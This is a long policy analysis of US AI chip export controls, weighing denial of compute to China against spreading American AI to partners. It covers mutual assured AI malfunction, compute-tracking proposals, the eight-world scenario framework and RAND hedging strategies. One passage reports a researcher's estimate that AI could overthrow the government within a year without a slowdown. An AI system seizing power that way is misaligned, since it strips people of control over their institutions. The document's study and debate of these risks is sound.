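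Chips also allow controls that uranium does not. A chip could estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it from several known points, and shut down if it had crossed a border. It could also require regular authorisation to keep running, or refuse to connect to unapproved chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the location check to be accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which they consider enough to identify the country. That would often be too imprecise around Hong Kong, which borders Shenzhen in mainland China, or Singapore, which borders Malaysia.

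The analogy is weaker in other respects. Uranium for power stations is normally much less enriched than uranium for bombs, so inspectors can measure the difference, but the same AI chip can be used to recommend videos, design drugs or train a model that writes cyberweapons. Companies also make AI chips by the million. Losing track of 1% of the H200s held in Hong Kong would leave about 6,000 chips unaccounted for, roughly three times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

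Remote access is a bigger problem because chips, unlike uranium, can be used over the internet. A Chinese company can train a model on chips that never leave Malaysia, and a location check would not detect this. The November 2026 rule therefore had to cover who rents the chips. Once training is finished, the customer can copy the model's weights anywhere.

These differences make denial leakier than nuclear controls. Whether the leaks matter depends on the purpose of denial. A terrorist group might need only one dangerous model, so a single stolen file could defeat the policy. A rival trying to match American AI needs large amounts of compute every year, and smuggling may supply only part of it.

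### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the AI race by a clear margin. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would sabotage any such attempt before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

The argument is that a rival racing towards superintelligence puts everyone in danger if it loses control of its AI, and can dictate terms to everyone else if it keeps control. Other countries therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and they have several ways to do it.

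They could begin by spying on the developers, then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help hide the damage. If that failed, they could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defending against all this would be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get inside.

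*Superintelligence Strategy* treats mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the default, requiring no treaty, but argues that governments should make it safer. Each side should explain which actions it would treat as escalation, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary commercial services by mistake. The paper also suggests an agreement not to fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. Its hoped-for outcome is détente, with several countries supervising a slow, careful development of superintelligence and sharing the benefits.

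In this plan, chip controls are mainly for terrorists and rogue states, which threats may not deter. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose unrestricted chip sales and want to stop smuggling to China. But they do not expect to keep advanced AI from China, and they hope careful American tracking would encourage Beijing to track its own chips. If MAIM works, a lead gained through denial is also less useful, because rivals would sabotage the leader before it could use the lead decisively. Denial could even make sabotage more likely if it left China no other way to catch up.

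Some evidence suggests that data centres are vulnerable to attack. According to Phenomenal World (2026), a journal of political economy, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. Iran was already at war, though, so the attacks do not show that a country at peace would risk a war to stop an AI project.

It is also unclear when a country would act. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the risk is unacceptable. A rival could reach that conclusion too early because of bad intelligence, or too late because the crucial advance was an algorithm nobody outside the laboratory had seen. Aschenbrenner also expected countries to be tempted to attack each other's clusters, but he thought this would make the period dangerously unstable.

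### Whether compute is a good proxy for military use

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute is a poor measure of the danger an AI system poses. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, helps small models recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Limits on the largest clusters would not affect Ukraine's models or those trained on Zhousidun.

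Gupta and Reddie also blame the compute thresholds for the policy's instability. Washington never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent, so officials could change the thresholds without showing that the danger had changed. This argument fits the end of the Diffusion Rule, which BIS did not justify by any change in the danger.

Gupta and Reddie would test what AI systems can do. A cyber test, for example, would measure how quickly a model finds and exploits weaknesses in sample software, and testers would repeat it on ordinary hardware. If mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds. They do not claim that compute is irrelevant, and they accept that developers could train models to do well on such tests.

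Supporters of denial can concede the point about drones, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a separate manufacturing problem. They fear the most capable general models, and the evidence for that fear has grown. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, including to the financial system and critical infrastructure. Mythos is his own company's model, but the US government also took it seriously enough to restrict it in June.

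Gupta and Reddie's example of DeepSeek is less convincing. They note that DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that complied with export controls, but those chips had about the same processing power as an H100. So the example shows that the early limits were loose, and it shows little about what DeepSeek could have done with much less compute.

Their criticism is strongest against the original aim of the October 2022 controls, slowing China's military modernisation, because much of that modernisation needs little compute. It is weaker against the aim of keeping China from reaching superintelligence first. It also shows that the 95% correlation cannot settle the matter, because benchmark scores do not measure military usefulness.

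### Whether denial provokes the race

Critics also argue that treating AI as a contest for survival makes the contest more dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's memo helps create the world it claims to describe. The essay draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to eliminate the great threats of the 20th century because they framed them as dangers to the nation, to be met with force and deterrence, rather than as dangers to humanity.

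Amodei replied to a similar objection in the ChinaTalk interview. If the United States and China are evenly matched, he said, it will be rational for both to keep pushing ahead and nothing will stop them. A clear leader has room to slow down. Aschenbrenner gave the example that a two-year lead would let the United States delay for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safer, while a two-month lead would not.

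He also thought a treaty between equals would fail. Cold War agreements could last because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would not change the balance. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, one secret project could upset it.

This reply depends on the leader using its lead to slow down. Amodei himself counted three to five American companies near the frontier, and denying chips to China does not stop them from racing one another. The reply also depends on the controls lengthening the lead. If they mainly prompt Beijing to spend more on its own chips and models, they could intensify the race without lengthening the lead.

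### What would lead supporters to drop denial

Aschenbrenner comes closest to naming an end point for denial. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on dangerous AI and rules on safety. In the chapter proposing this deal, he does not say what evidence would show that denial had failed. He treats China's ability to make adequate chips as a reason to protect American secrets better.

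Hendrycks and colleagues list things to measure, such as the number of advanced chips whose location is unknown and the share of advanced chips that a country makes at home, but give no values at which policy should change. Their general rule is that governments should let a dual-use technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. Good evidence that AI had made cyber defence easier than attack would therefore weaken their case for restricting cyber-capable models. They currently think AI often favours attackers, partly because operators of power grids and water systems are slow to fix their software.

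If chips are the most important controllable factor, as Chhabra claims, China should struggle to catch up without them. DeepSeek's R1 was an early challenge to this. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted that DeepSeek had in some respects come close to American frontier models at lower cost, but concluded that this made the controls even more important. He may have been right, given the chips DeepSeek had. But if supporters see a wide gap as proof that denial works and a narrow one as proof that it needs strengthening, the size of the gap could never give them a reason to abandon it.

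In his 2026 essay, Amodei described chip controls as one of several measures that "preserve optionality" while governments learn more, but said these measures were not enough. A policy meant to gain time should end or change once governments have learned what they were waiting for. A supporter who accepted that could say in advance, for instance, how many advanced chips China would have to make domestically each year before the controls were no longer worth keeping.

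## The case for spreading American AI abroad

Those who would spread American AI abroad usually think a country gains more from using a technology widely than from being first to build the most capable version, which matters most to supporters of denial. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases this view on past industrial revolutions, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base theirs on how slowly organisations adopt new tools. The Trump administration and Nvidia argue that foreign customers who build on American technology will find it hard to leave, and only this commercial argument gives a reason to sell chips to China.

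### Ding's history of great powers

*The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) attributes Britain's rise during the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1780 to 1840, more to iron machinery, which spread through many British industries, than to cotton textile inventions such as the spinning jenny. Many accounts credit the textile inventions. Britain's rivals had better universities for expert scientists and engineers, but Britain's mechanics' institutes taught practical mechanics to far more people.

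The United States overtook Britain in productivity during the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, without making the most sophisticated machinery. Factories in almost every branch of American industry adopted machine tools, which produce interchangeable parts. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Land-grant colleges and technical institutes trained many competent engineers, and common standards for screw threads and other components helped the machines spread.

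Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, also covers Japan, a challenger that fell short. In the 1980s, Japan led in industries such as memory chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected its economy to overtake America's. In Ding's account, the United States kept its lead because it spread computers more widely through its economy.

In each case, a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after many industries have learned to use it, which takes complementary inventions and workers who can adapt it. Ding said in a newspaper interview, reprinted in part in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), that electricity raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo. A country that spreads the technology across its industries faster than its rivals grows faster for a long time and can turn its larger economy into military power.

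Ding therefore measures "diffusion capacity", a country's ability to move new technology from leading laboratories into ordinary businesses. He told a Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that, by this measure, China was far from a scientific and technological superpower. In 2024 he counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. He uses this count as a rough guide to where a country can train AI engineers.

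His recommendations are almost all domestic, such as more money for community colleges and for centres that help small manufacturers adopt new technology. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), also by Ding, contrasts this "diffusion marathon" with a sprint to artificial general intelligence. He thinks the United States cannot cut China off from AI, but he does not argue that it should equip other countries.

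Ding's theory supports an export policy only if foreign adoption strengthens the supplier as well as the adopter. FAI argues that it does, because companies that win foreign markets can reinvest the revenue in better algorithms and more compute. Georgetown Law adds that the systems a country adopts affect its rules on data, procurement and public services, which gives the exporter political influence. Both arguments are plausible, but neither follows from Ding's cases, in which the countries that used the machines gained the most.

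The theory is also a poor argument for selling to a rival. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) cites Ding to argue against controls on compute, and adds that China can make its own chips or find algorithms that need fewer of them. But companies need compute to use AI as well as to invent it. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud unit, as saying in May 2025 that tighter American controls would widen the gap between the two countries in AI adoption. If he was right, denying China compute slows AI adoption there, and Ding considers adoption decisive.

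### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve in months, but a hospital or bank must change its procedures, train its staff and show that a system is reliable before depending on it. They expect the economic effects to take decades.

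Because of that pace, they prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience means strengthening the defences that attackers must get through, whatever tools the attackers have. Nonproliferation, in their sense, means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through export controls, licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. They think governments could not enforce such limits for long, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. The limits would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one breach or bad decision could harm everyone.

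*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formalises part of this argument for open-weight models. The paper assumes that each group without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so its chance of still lacking one after *t* years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, Commey assumes rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, about 61% of the adversaries but only 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so publishing the model would help a larger share of defenders than of adversaries. Commey stresses that publishing could still be worse than withholding if it enabled many amateur attackers.

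This is a reason to supply partners, since a Kenyan bank or a Polish power company is also a defender, but it is not a reason to sell to a rival. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology has less reason to fear such sales, but could still refuse them for ordinary military reasons.

Anthropic's Mythos model is a difficult case for this view. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Anthropic had kept Mythos private, which gave American companies a head start on fixing the software weaknesses it had found. Patel attributed that head start to America's larger supply of compute. Narayanan and Kapoor could welcome the repairs as resilience. But if defenders had time to make them only because an American company was ahead, resilience may depend partly on a lead.

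### The AI Action Plan and the exports programme

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards", as quoted in American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. It proposed exporting the whole American "stack", from chips and models to applications, to countries willing to join an American-led alliance, and warned that they would otherwise turn to rivals. The administration also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls on China, so the plan combined spreading AI to partners with denying compute to a rival.

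An executive order issued with the plan directed the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose complete packages of hardware, models, security and applications, and the government would help with financing and diplomacy. That month, the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended a similar combination of keeping militarily useful compute from China and making the United States the preferred AI partner of undecided countries.

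Public support for exports can easily go to deals that companies would have made anyway. CNAS (2025), in its December advice on the programme, proposed concentrating on "swing markets", where companies may invest less than American strategic interests justify, and spending public money only on exports that companies would not have made without it. By that standard, the number of signed contracts is a poor measure of success. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that American companies already wanted to build would count for less than a smaller one in a country they had ignored.

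Public money is also limited. Georgetown Law suggests using the US International Development Finance Corporation, which lends and invests in developing countries and had about $43 billion committed in fiscal 2025. That is roughly 6% of what the biggest American technology companies are expected to spend on compute clusters in 2026, and the corporation must also finance roads, mines and power stations.

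Supporters can point to competition for these markets. RAND research cited by Georgetown Law found that Chinese models' share of global use rose from about 3% to 13% after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with the largest gains in developing countries and countries closer to China. Chinese organisations had also announced 32% more international agreements on AI than American ones. But the jump after R1 weakens the argument that early suppliers keep their customers, because many people evidently changed models quickly.

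### Network effects and switching costs

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as others join. For AI chips, the effect works mainly through software. Programmers write tools for the most common chips, those tools attract more buyers, and more buyers attract more programmers. Nvidia's main advantage of this kind is CUDA, the platform developers have used to program its chips since 2007.

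Switching costs are what a customer must spend to change suppliers, for example on rewriting software, retraining staff and testing everything again. Suppose, using invented figures, that another supplier's chips would save a company $30 million over the three years it expects to use them. If switching costs $50 million, the company stays with its current supplier. If its government pays half, the company spends only $25 million, so it switches. Switching costs can therefore protect a supplier against a slightly better product, but much less against a government willing to subsidize the switch.

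The difficulty of switching suppliers also varies along the supply chain. A person can try another chatbot in minutes, while a ministry that has moved its records and security systems to one cloud company may need years to leave. The case for spreading American AI to partners is therefore strongest for cloud services and the software that organisations build on them. Winter-Levy notes that running a trained model may need fewer cutting-edge chips than training one, so Chinese suppliers could compete for this business before they can match the best American hardware.

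### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Nvidia applies the same reasoning to China. Huang told Patel that half the world's AI developers are there and that the United States should not give them up. He compared Nvidia's position to that of the x86 and ARM processor designs, whose users have stayed for decades because so much software depends on them. He argued that if Chinese developers write open models for Huawei's chips, those models will also run best on Huawei's chips in the Middle East and the developing world. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, similarly defended the H20 sales, warning that a ban would help Huawei grow into a global competitor.

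Patel replied that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without preventing strong Chinese competitors. He also noted that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which suggests that a capable developer can move between them. Huang answered that computing platforms, unlike cars, are hard to replace, and that moving a model to another platform takes a lot of work. Both can be right, because leading developers have the resources to do that work, while a small company in Nairobi may have to use whatever works immediately.

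Huang also said that China already has plenty of compute and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Chinese executives have also complained of shortages. CSIS quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was.

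Selling American chips to China creates useful dependence only under fairly narrow conditions, when Chinese developers could manage without the chips but would rather not. If Chinese chips are much worse than Nvidia's, selling Nvidia's chips gives China a capability it would otherwise lack. If they are nearly as good, developers can switch to them whenever Beijing asks.

Washington would also struggle to use this dependence as leverage, because each threat to cut off supply gives buyers a reason to prepare alternatives. An expert interviewed by the World Economic Forum (2025) expected China to invest even more in its own chips after sales resumed, in case the restrictions returned. Washington's reversals over the H20 probably encouraged that investment.

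### Diversion, scarcity and Chinese substitutes

Chips sold to partners can end up in China, which supporters of exports mostly treat as a reason to attach conditions to sales. Georgetown Law wants export controls to act as a "security perimeter", with easier access for partners that meet security requirements. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that hardware controls alone can stop China from developing advanced AI, but describes the Chip Security Act as an attempt to prevent this kind of diversion. Conditions can also put off buyers, so a supplier that demanded no safeguards would keep more customers but have more chips diverted. NYU DRI points out that cumbersome restrictions change buyers' incentives, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that middle-tier countries might gradually move towards their own systems and open-weight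 models.

Scarcity is a harder objection, because American laboratories cannot use a chip that is sent abroad. Huang replied that American laboratories get the first chance to buy Nvidia's newest chips, and that the United States is constrained by energy. If American data centres are waiting for electricity, a chip might be in use sooner in the Gulf, where governments offer both electricity and capital. That reply fails when American customers have the electricity but cannot get the chips. While other buyers are waiting, Nvidia loses little revenue to export controls, but it could still lose customers years later because of them.

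The strongest objection to selling chips to China is that it is determined to build its own. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that China absorbs foreign know-how and then pushes foreign companies out. Huang called the assumption that Nvidia would lose the market anyway a "loser attitude", but Beijing's refusal to admit most H200s supports that assumption. The objection matters less for Brazil or India, where the main question is whether China can make enough chips to export. Winter-Levy thought in 2024 that China would probably keep its limited supply at home. That would give American companies time to establish themselves, but it would also leave partners facing American conditions with fewer alternatives.

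### What would count against diffusion

Ding expects AI to spread over decades. Large productivity gains within a few years, mostly in the country with the best models, would be strong evidence against this view. The most likely cause would be AI that could do the slow work of adoption itself, such as redesigning a factory's processes, because a shortage of trained people would then hold countries back much less.

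Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would weaken if a capability gave its holder a large advantage before even well-prepared defenders could respond. The case for the exports programme would weaken if partners that had good American offers kept buying Chinese systems, or if they changed suppliers as easily as chatbot users did after R1.

Huang said it would be horrible for the United States if a DeepSeek model came out first on Huawei's chips. Such a release would support his warning if it happened under an American sales ban, but if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely at the time, it would suggest that sales do not create the dependence he expects. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports make it hard to tell whether Chinese companies moved to Huawei in 2026 by choice. The restrictions do show that Beijing can override companies' preferences, which is a problem for a strategy that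 relies on those preferences.

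## Strategies that hedge between the two views

The case for denying compute mostly assumes that AI will soon speed up its own development, while the case for spreading AI to partners mostly assumes that it will change the world slowly. Some analysts think nobody can yet know which assumption is true, and that governments should therefore plan for both and change policy as evidence arrives.

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's *Foreign Affairs* article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a method for hedging between the two views. Sullivan was Joe Biden's national security adviser when the administration wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, and Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. They argue that every confident proposal about AI policy rests on hidden assumptions about the future, and that the United States could lose its lead if it builds its strategy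 on the wrong ones.

### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions and allow two answers to each.

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or to "bounded and jagged" intelligence? Superintelligence here must also be able to keep improving itself. Bounded AI reaches limits, at least for a while. Jagged AI is excellent at some tasks, such as coding, but struggles with others that need judgement or physical skill.
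- Will catching up be easy or hard? A rival could steal model weights, find better ways to train on older chips, or use distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Catching up is hard if frontier AI also depends on hardware, data and expertise that a rival cannot copy quickly.
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI widely and planning to imitate American breakthroughs?

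The answers combine into eight worlds. The table summarises their advice for each, with a dash where they give none.

| World | Export controls and secrecy | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China racing | Tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as enforcement allows | – |
| 2. Superintelligence, hard to catch up, China not racing | Protect weights, compute and talent; keep China from buying failed AI companies' intellectual property | Give allies and partners secure, selective access |
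| 3. Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China racing | Useless if China has its own chips and software; otherwise they buy some time | Compete for global deployment if China has its own chips and software |
| 4. Superintelligence, easy to catch up, China not racing | Possibly block others during a brief lead | Spread safe, democratic systems before China fills the gap |
| 5. Bounded AI, hard to catch up, China racing | Still valuable, if they do not hinder deployment abroad | Get American and allied systems into wide use early |
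| 6. Bounded AI, hard to catch up, China not racing | Keep critical elements at home | Welcome partners, putting safety before speed |
| 7. Bounded AI, easy to catch up, China racing | Little benefit, and possibly harmful | Make it a core part of foreign policy; publish or widely license safe models |
| 8. Bounded AI, easy to catch up, China not racing | – | Make American and allied systems the default worldwide |

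They recommend some form of diffusion in almost every scenario, but the form varies, as it does between Georgetown Law's fast-copy and bottlenecked scenarios.

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls by name only in the four worlds where China is racing. But they also expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first. China could then use every advanced chip it had already bought, so a government that relaxed its controls because China was not racing might have helped it to race later.

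The three questions also depend on one another more than the table suggests. The article acknowledges that export controls can make catching up harder. If Chinese developers fall behind because they lack chips, officials might conclude that catching up is hard even without the controls and that selling them more chips is safe. Those sales would then make catching up easier.

### From eight worlds to a policy

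Officials using this method first choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether each proposed policy makes sense there. They then test the policy against the worlds in which the United States is most exposed, above all the one where AI reaches superintelligence, catching up is difficult and China is racing, even if they think that world unlikely. Finally, they hedge by looking for policies that work in several worlds, preferring those they can reverse, and identifying any that would do serious damage if the base case were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman also want the government to have a plan ready for each of the eight worlds.

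Sullivan and Feldman do not apply the test to the H200 sales, but the sales show how it works. They fail the test in a base case of bounded AI, difficult catch-up and a racing China, because controls would be slowing China down. They fail more badly if superintelligence is possible, and are easiest to defend if China could get equivalent computing power anyway. Washington can stop granting licences but cannot take back chips that Nvidia has already delivered. Renting American cloud services to a Brazilian company does better on the test, because it helps to establish American systems early if AI is bounded, and the provider can end the service if AI turns out to be much more dangerous.

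Sullivan and Feldman ask the intelligence agencies to track how fast the frontier advances, how fast others reproduce new capabilities, and how Chinese investment changes. The agencies would then update the odds of each world, and senior officials would recommend changes when a different world began to look most likely.

Sullivan and Feldman's article gives no thresholds for changing policy. In mid-2025, *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, put leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek roughly half a year behind the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman do not say whether a gap of that size means that catching up is easy or hard. It could be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself, but would hardly matter if organisations took years to adopt the technology. Without agreed thresholds, officials who like the current policy can always reply that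 the signals have not moved far enough. Signposts and triggers are meant to solve this problem.

### Two RAND strategies for an uncertain path

RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) starts from the same uncertainty. Matt Chessen, who presents the strategy for RAND, describes seven archetypal approaches to superintelligence, among them a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each relies on unsettled assumptions. The United States can lose options by committing to an approach too early or by waiting too long.

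Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the advice in his newsletter as spending money now to preserve options (Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). He wrote that the money would go to AI safety, preparing society for disruption, modernising the security agencies, writing emergency plans, and tools to understand frontier systems and the compute behind them, at home and abroad. A hedging government especially needs these tools because it has to collect evidence before it can act on it.

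In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are less concerned with who leads. Whatever course AI takes, they would give priority to avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. They do not propose a way to win the race to AGI or to slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

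### Trading access for concessions

The leverage strategy that Winter-Levy described in 2024 looks like a natural hedge, because Washington can tighten or loosen the terms for each country separately. Its supporters disagree about what Washington should ask for.

Some would ask countries for concessions only on AI itself in return for American chips. Winter-Levy names Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, who would apply conditions mainly to the largest concentrations of compute. A country might have to protect model weights from theft, report AI incidents, keep a register of its advanced chips and require data centres to check their customers.

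Others would ask for almost anything Washington wants from another government. A buyer might have to drop Huawei, end joint military exercises with China, host American forces, reduce its trade surplus or change its votes at the United Nations.

Leicht's version is closer to the broader one. He places it between two other ideas of winning the AI race, military superiority and economic dominance through sales. A great power would give middle powers AI in return for natural resources or manufacturing capacity, under exclusive deals that tie them to its side and shut its rival out of their markets. Leicht sees precedents in Biden's Diffusion Rule and in China's Belt and Road Initiative, which finances infrastructure abroad. He thought China could not yet restrict AI exports in this way because it was behind in both compute and models.

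He names three variables that should decide among these strategies.

- Military usefulness. If AI's main value is military, a government can keep it locked down and still benefit. If the value is mainly economic, a lead only pays once companies and allies are using the technology.
- The gap between the best models and those anyone can get. A wider gap makes exclusive access worth more to partners, while a narrow one makes secrecy almost pointless.
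- The supply of compute. Washington has leverage only while the chips it controls are scarce and essential.

The last two resemble Sullivan and Feldman's question about catching up. Sullivan and Feldman discuss weapons and misuse within several worlds, but military usefulness is not one of their questions. It can change the answer by itself, because a bounded AI that never improved itself could still be excellent at finding submarines or breaking into power grids.

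Leverage therefore works best when AI is not a decisive weapon and few countries sell comparable chips. Better trade terms would not be worth the risk of sharing a decisive weapon, and partners who could buy comparable chips elsewhere would have little reason to make concessions. Winter-Levy notes that supporters want to bargain soon, before Chinese chip production reduces what Washington can demand, so saving leverage for later is also a poor strategy.

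Bargaining has other problems. American officials will trade chips for minor concessions if they undervalue them and lose deals to China if they overvalue them. Negotiation is also slow. Microsoft complained repeatedly about how long it took to get licences for its partnership with G42, even after G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing used the delay as evidence that Washington was arrogant and unreliable. Separate terms for each country, which one industry source called a "trustometer", also show every government how much Washington trusts it.

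Leicht describes a harder case for partners, in which the United States restricts its best models while China gives away or subsidises models that are about six months behind. A middle power would then choose between aligning with Washington on demanding terms and aligning with Beijing on easy ones. The more Washington demands, the more countries will accept the Chinese models.

### Measures that help in most worlds

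Better security for model weights helps in almost every scenario. Sullivan and Feldman consider it essential where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and still useful where AI is bounded but hard to copy. They expect secrecy to achieve little where copying is easy. But if copying is easy mainly because the weights can be stolen, better security could make copying hard.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American model weights, and he expects both parties to support requirements to stop it. He is speculating about the thefts, but a successful one would let China skip the training run that chip controls are meant to prevent.

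How much security is worthwhile depends on how much research it would hold back. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that laboratories should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, according to Patel's summary of the interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), China could steal an emerging superintelligence. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could overthrow the government within a year, and at those odds a pause is worth the lost research. If AI turns out to be bounded, a pause would sacrifice useful research for little benefit, but vetting staff and restricting access to weights would be worthwhile either way.

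Defensive preparation depends even less on forecasts. Sullivan and Feldman emphasise it most for scenarios where superintelligence is easy to copy, because Washington could not then keep dangerous AI from everyone. It would include stronger cyber defences, protection against engineered diseases and sturdier infrastructure. The same work would be useful if AI remains bounded, since bounded AI could also help attackers. Unlike a chip ban, it does not reduce a partner's access to anything, and Washington can share many of the results.

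Some domestic measures also help under either view. Sullivan and Feldman list energy, talent, basic research and manufacturing as sources of strength in most of the scenarios they consider. Winter-Levy found that nearly all the analysts and companies he surveyed supported more skilled immigration, research funding and faster permits for energy projects, whichever export strategy they preferred.

Some kinds of partner access are much easier to revoke than others. An American company can, within minutes, cut off a foreign customer who uses its model over the internet. It has less control over a data centre it owns abroad, because the host government could seize it, a risk Winter-Levy compares to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956. Once a partner owns the chips, Washington can refuse spare parts and new orders but cannot easily switch the chips off, and nobody can recall model weights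 once they are published.

Partners who believe Washington's promise of ownership expect to keep their AI infrastructure even if officials revise their view of AI. The directive on Anthropic's models showed them that they could lose access. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. A British hospital that had relied on either would have had a good reason to keep a second supplier, perhaps a Chinese open-weight model. Washington could reduce partners' fear of losing access by stating in advance what would lead it to suspend access and how much notice customers would get.

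*The Jensen Huang Panic*, a *Hindustan Times* column, defends a similar arrangement with the rival itself. It argues that by letting Chinese developers rent American chips offshore, Washington drew their business away from Chinese chipmakers and gained a chance to watch their work. A rental is easier to revoke than a sale, but the customer keeps any model it has trained. The column also cites a Reuters report that newly strengthened controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. This is probably weak evidence that access can be revoked quickly. Operators already over the November rule's limit still had months to get licences, so the rule is unlikely to explain much of an effect so soon.

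### Measures that pay only in some worlds

Sullivan and Feldman support a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project only in a race to a superintelligence that rivals cannot easily copy. Such a project might require new emergency powers over industry. If AI's capabilities were bounded, the same money would do more good helping companies adopt existing systems.

Publishing the weights of the strongest American models makes sense if rivals would soon have similar models anyway, since users would then build on American systems. But if catching up is hard, publication gives China a capability it could not have produced itself. The government cannot undo publication, so a cautious government would wait for good evidence that rivals can easily catch up.

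Chip controls are most useful when catching up depends on compute. They lose most of their value once China can make enough good chips itself. They may also be less effective if Chinese developers catch up through distillation, and Commey points out that the controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Subsidised data centres abroad make more sense if AI's capabilities are bounded and partners have other suppliers. If superintelligence were near, the United States might badly want the chips in those data centres at home.

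### What hedging costs

A government that hedges pays for preparations it may never need. RAND's proposals would cost money in every scenario, and while chips are scarce, those sent to partners are also unavailable to American laboratories.

Committing fully to one side can cost more than hedging. The political scientist Michael McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that complete separation from the Chinese economy would cost the US economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He adds that China's dependence on trade makes an invasion of Taiwan more expensive for Beijing. He prefers a "Goldilocks solution" between containment and cooperation. But this is mainly a compromise, chosen because both extremes look bad, whereas a hedge in Sullivan and Feldman's sense should shift towards one extreme if the evidence favours it.

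Hedging can also confuse other governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls, including the H200 decision, as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Beijing might find that reassuring or conclude that Washington is buying time. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the paper, Frelinger warns that countries behave unpredictably when they act on expectations about AGI, and that the transition creates many chances for misunderstanding.

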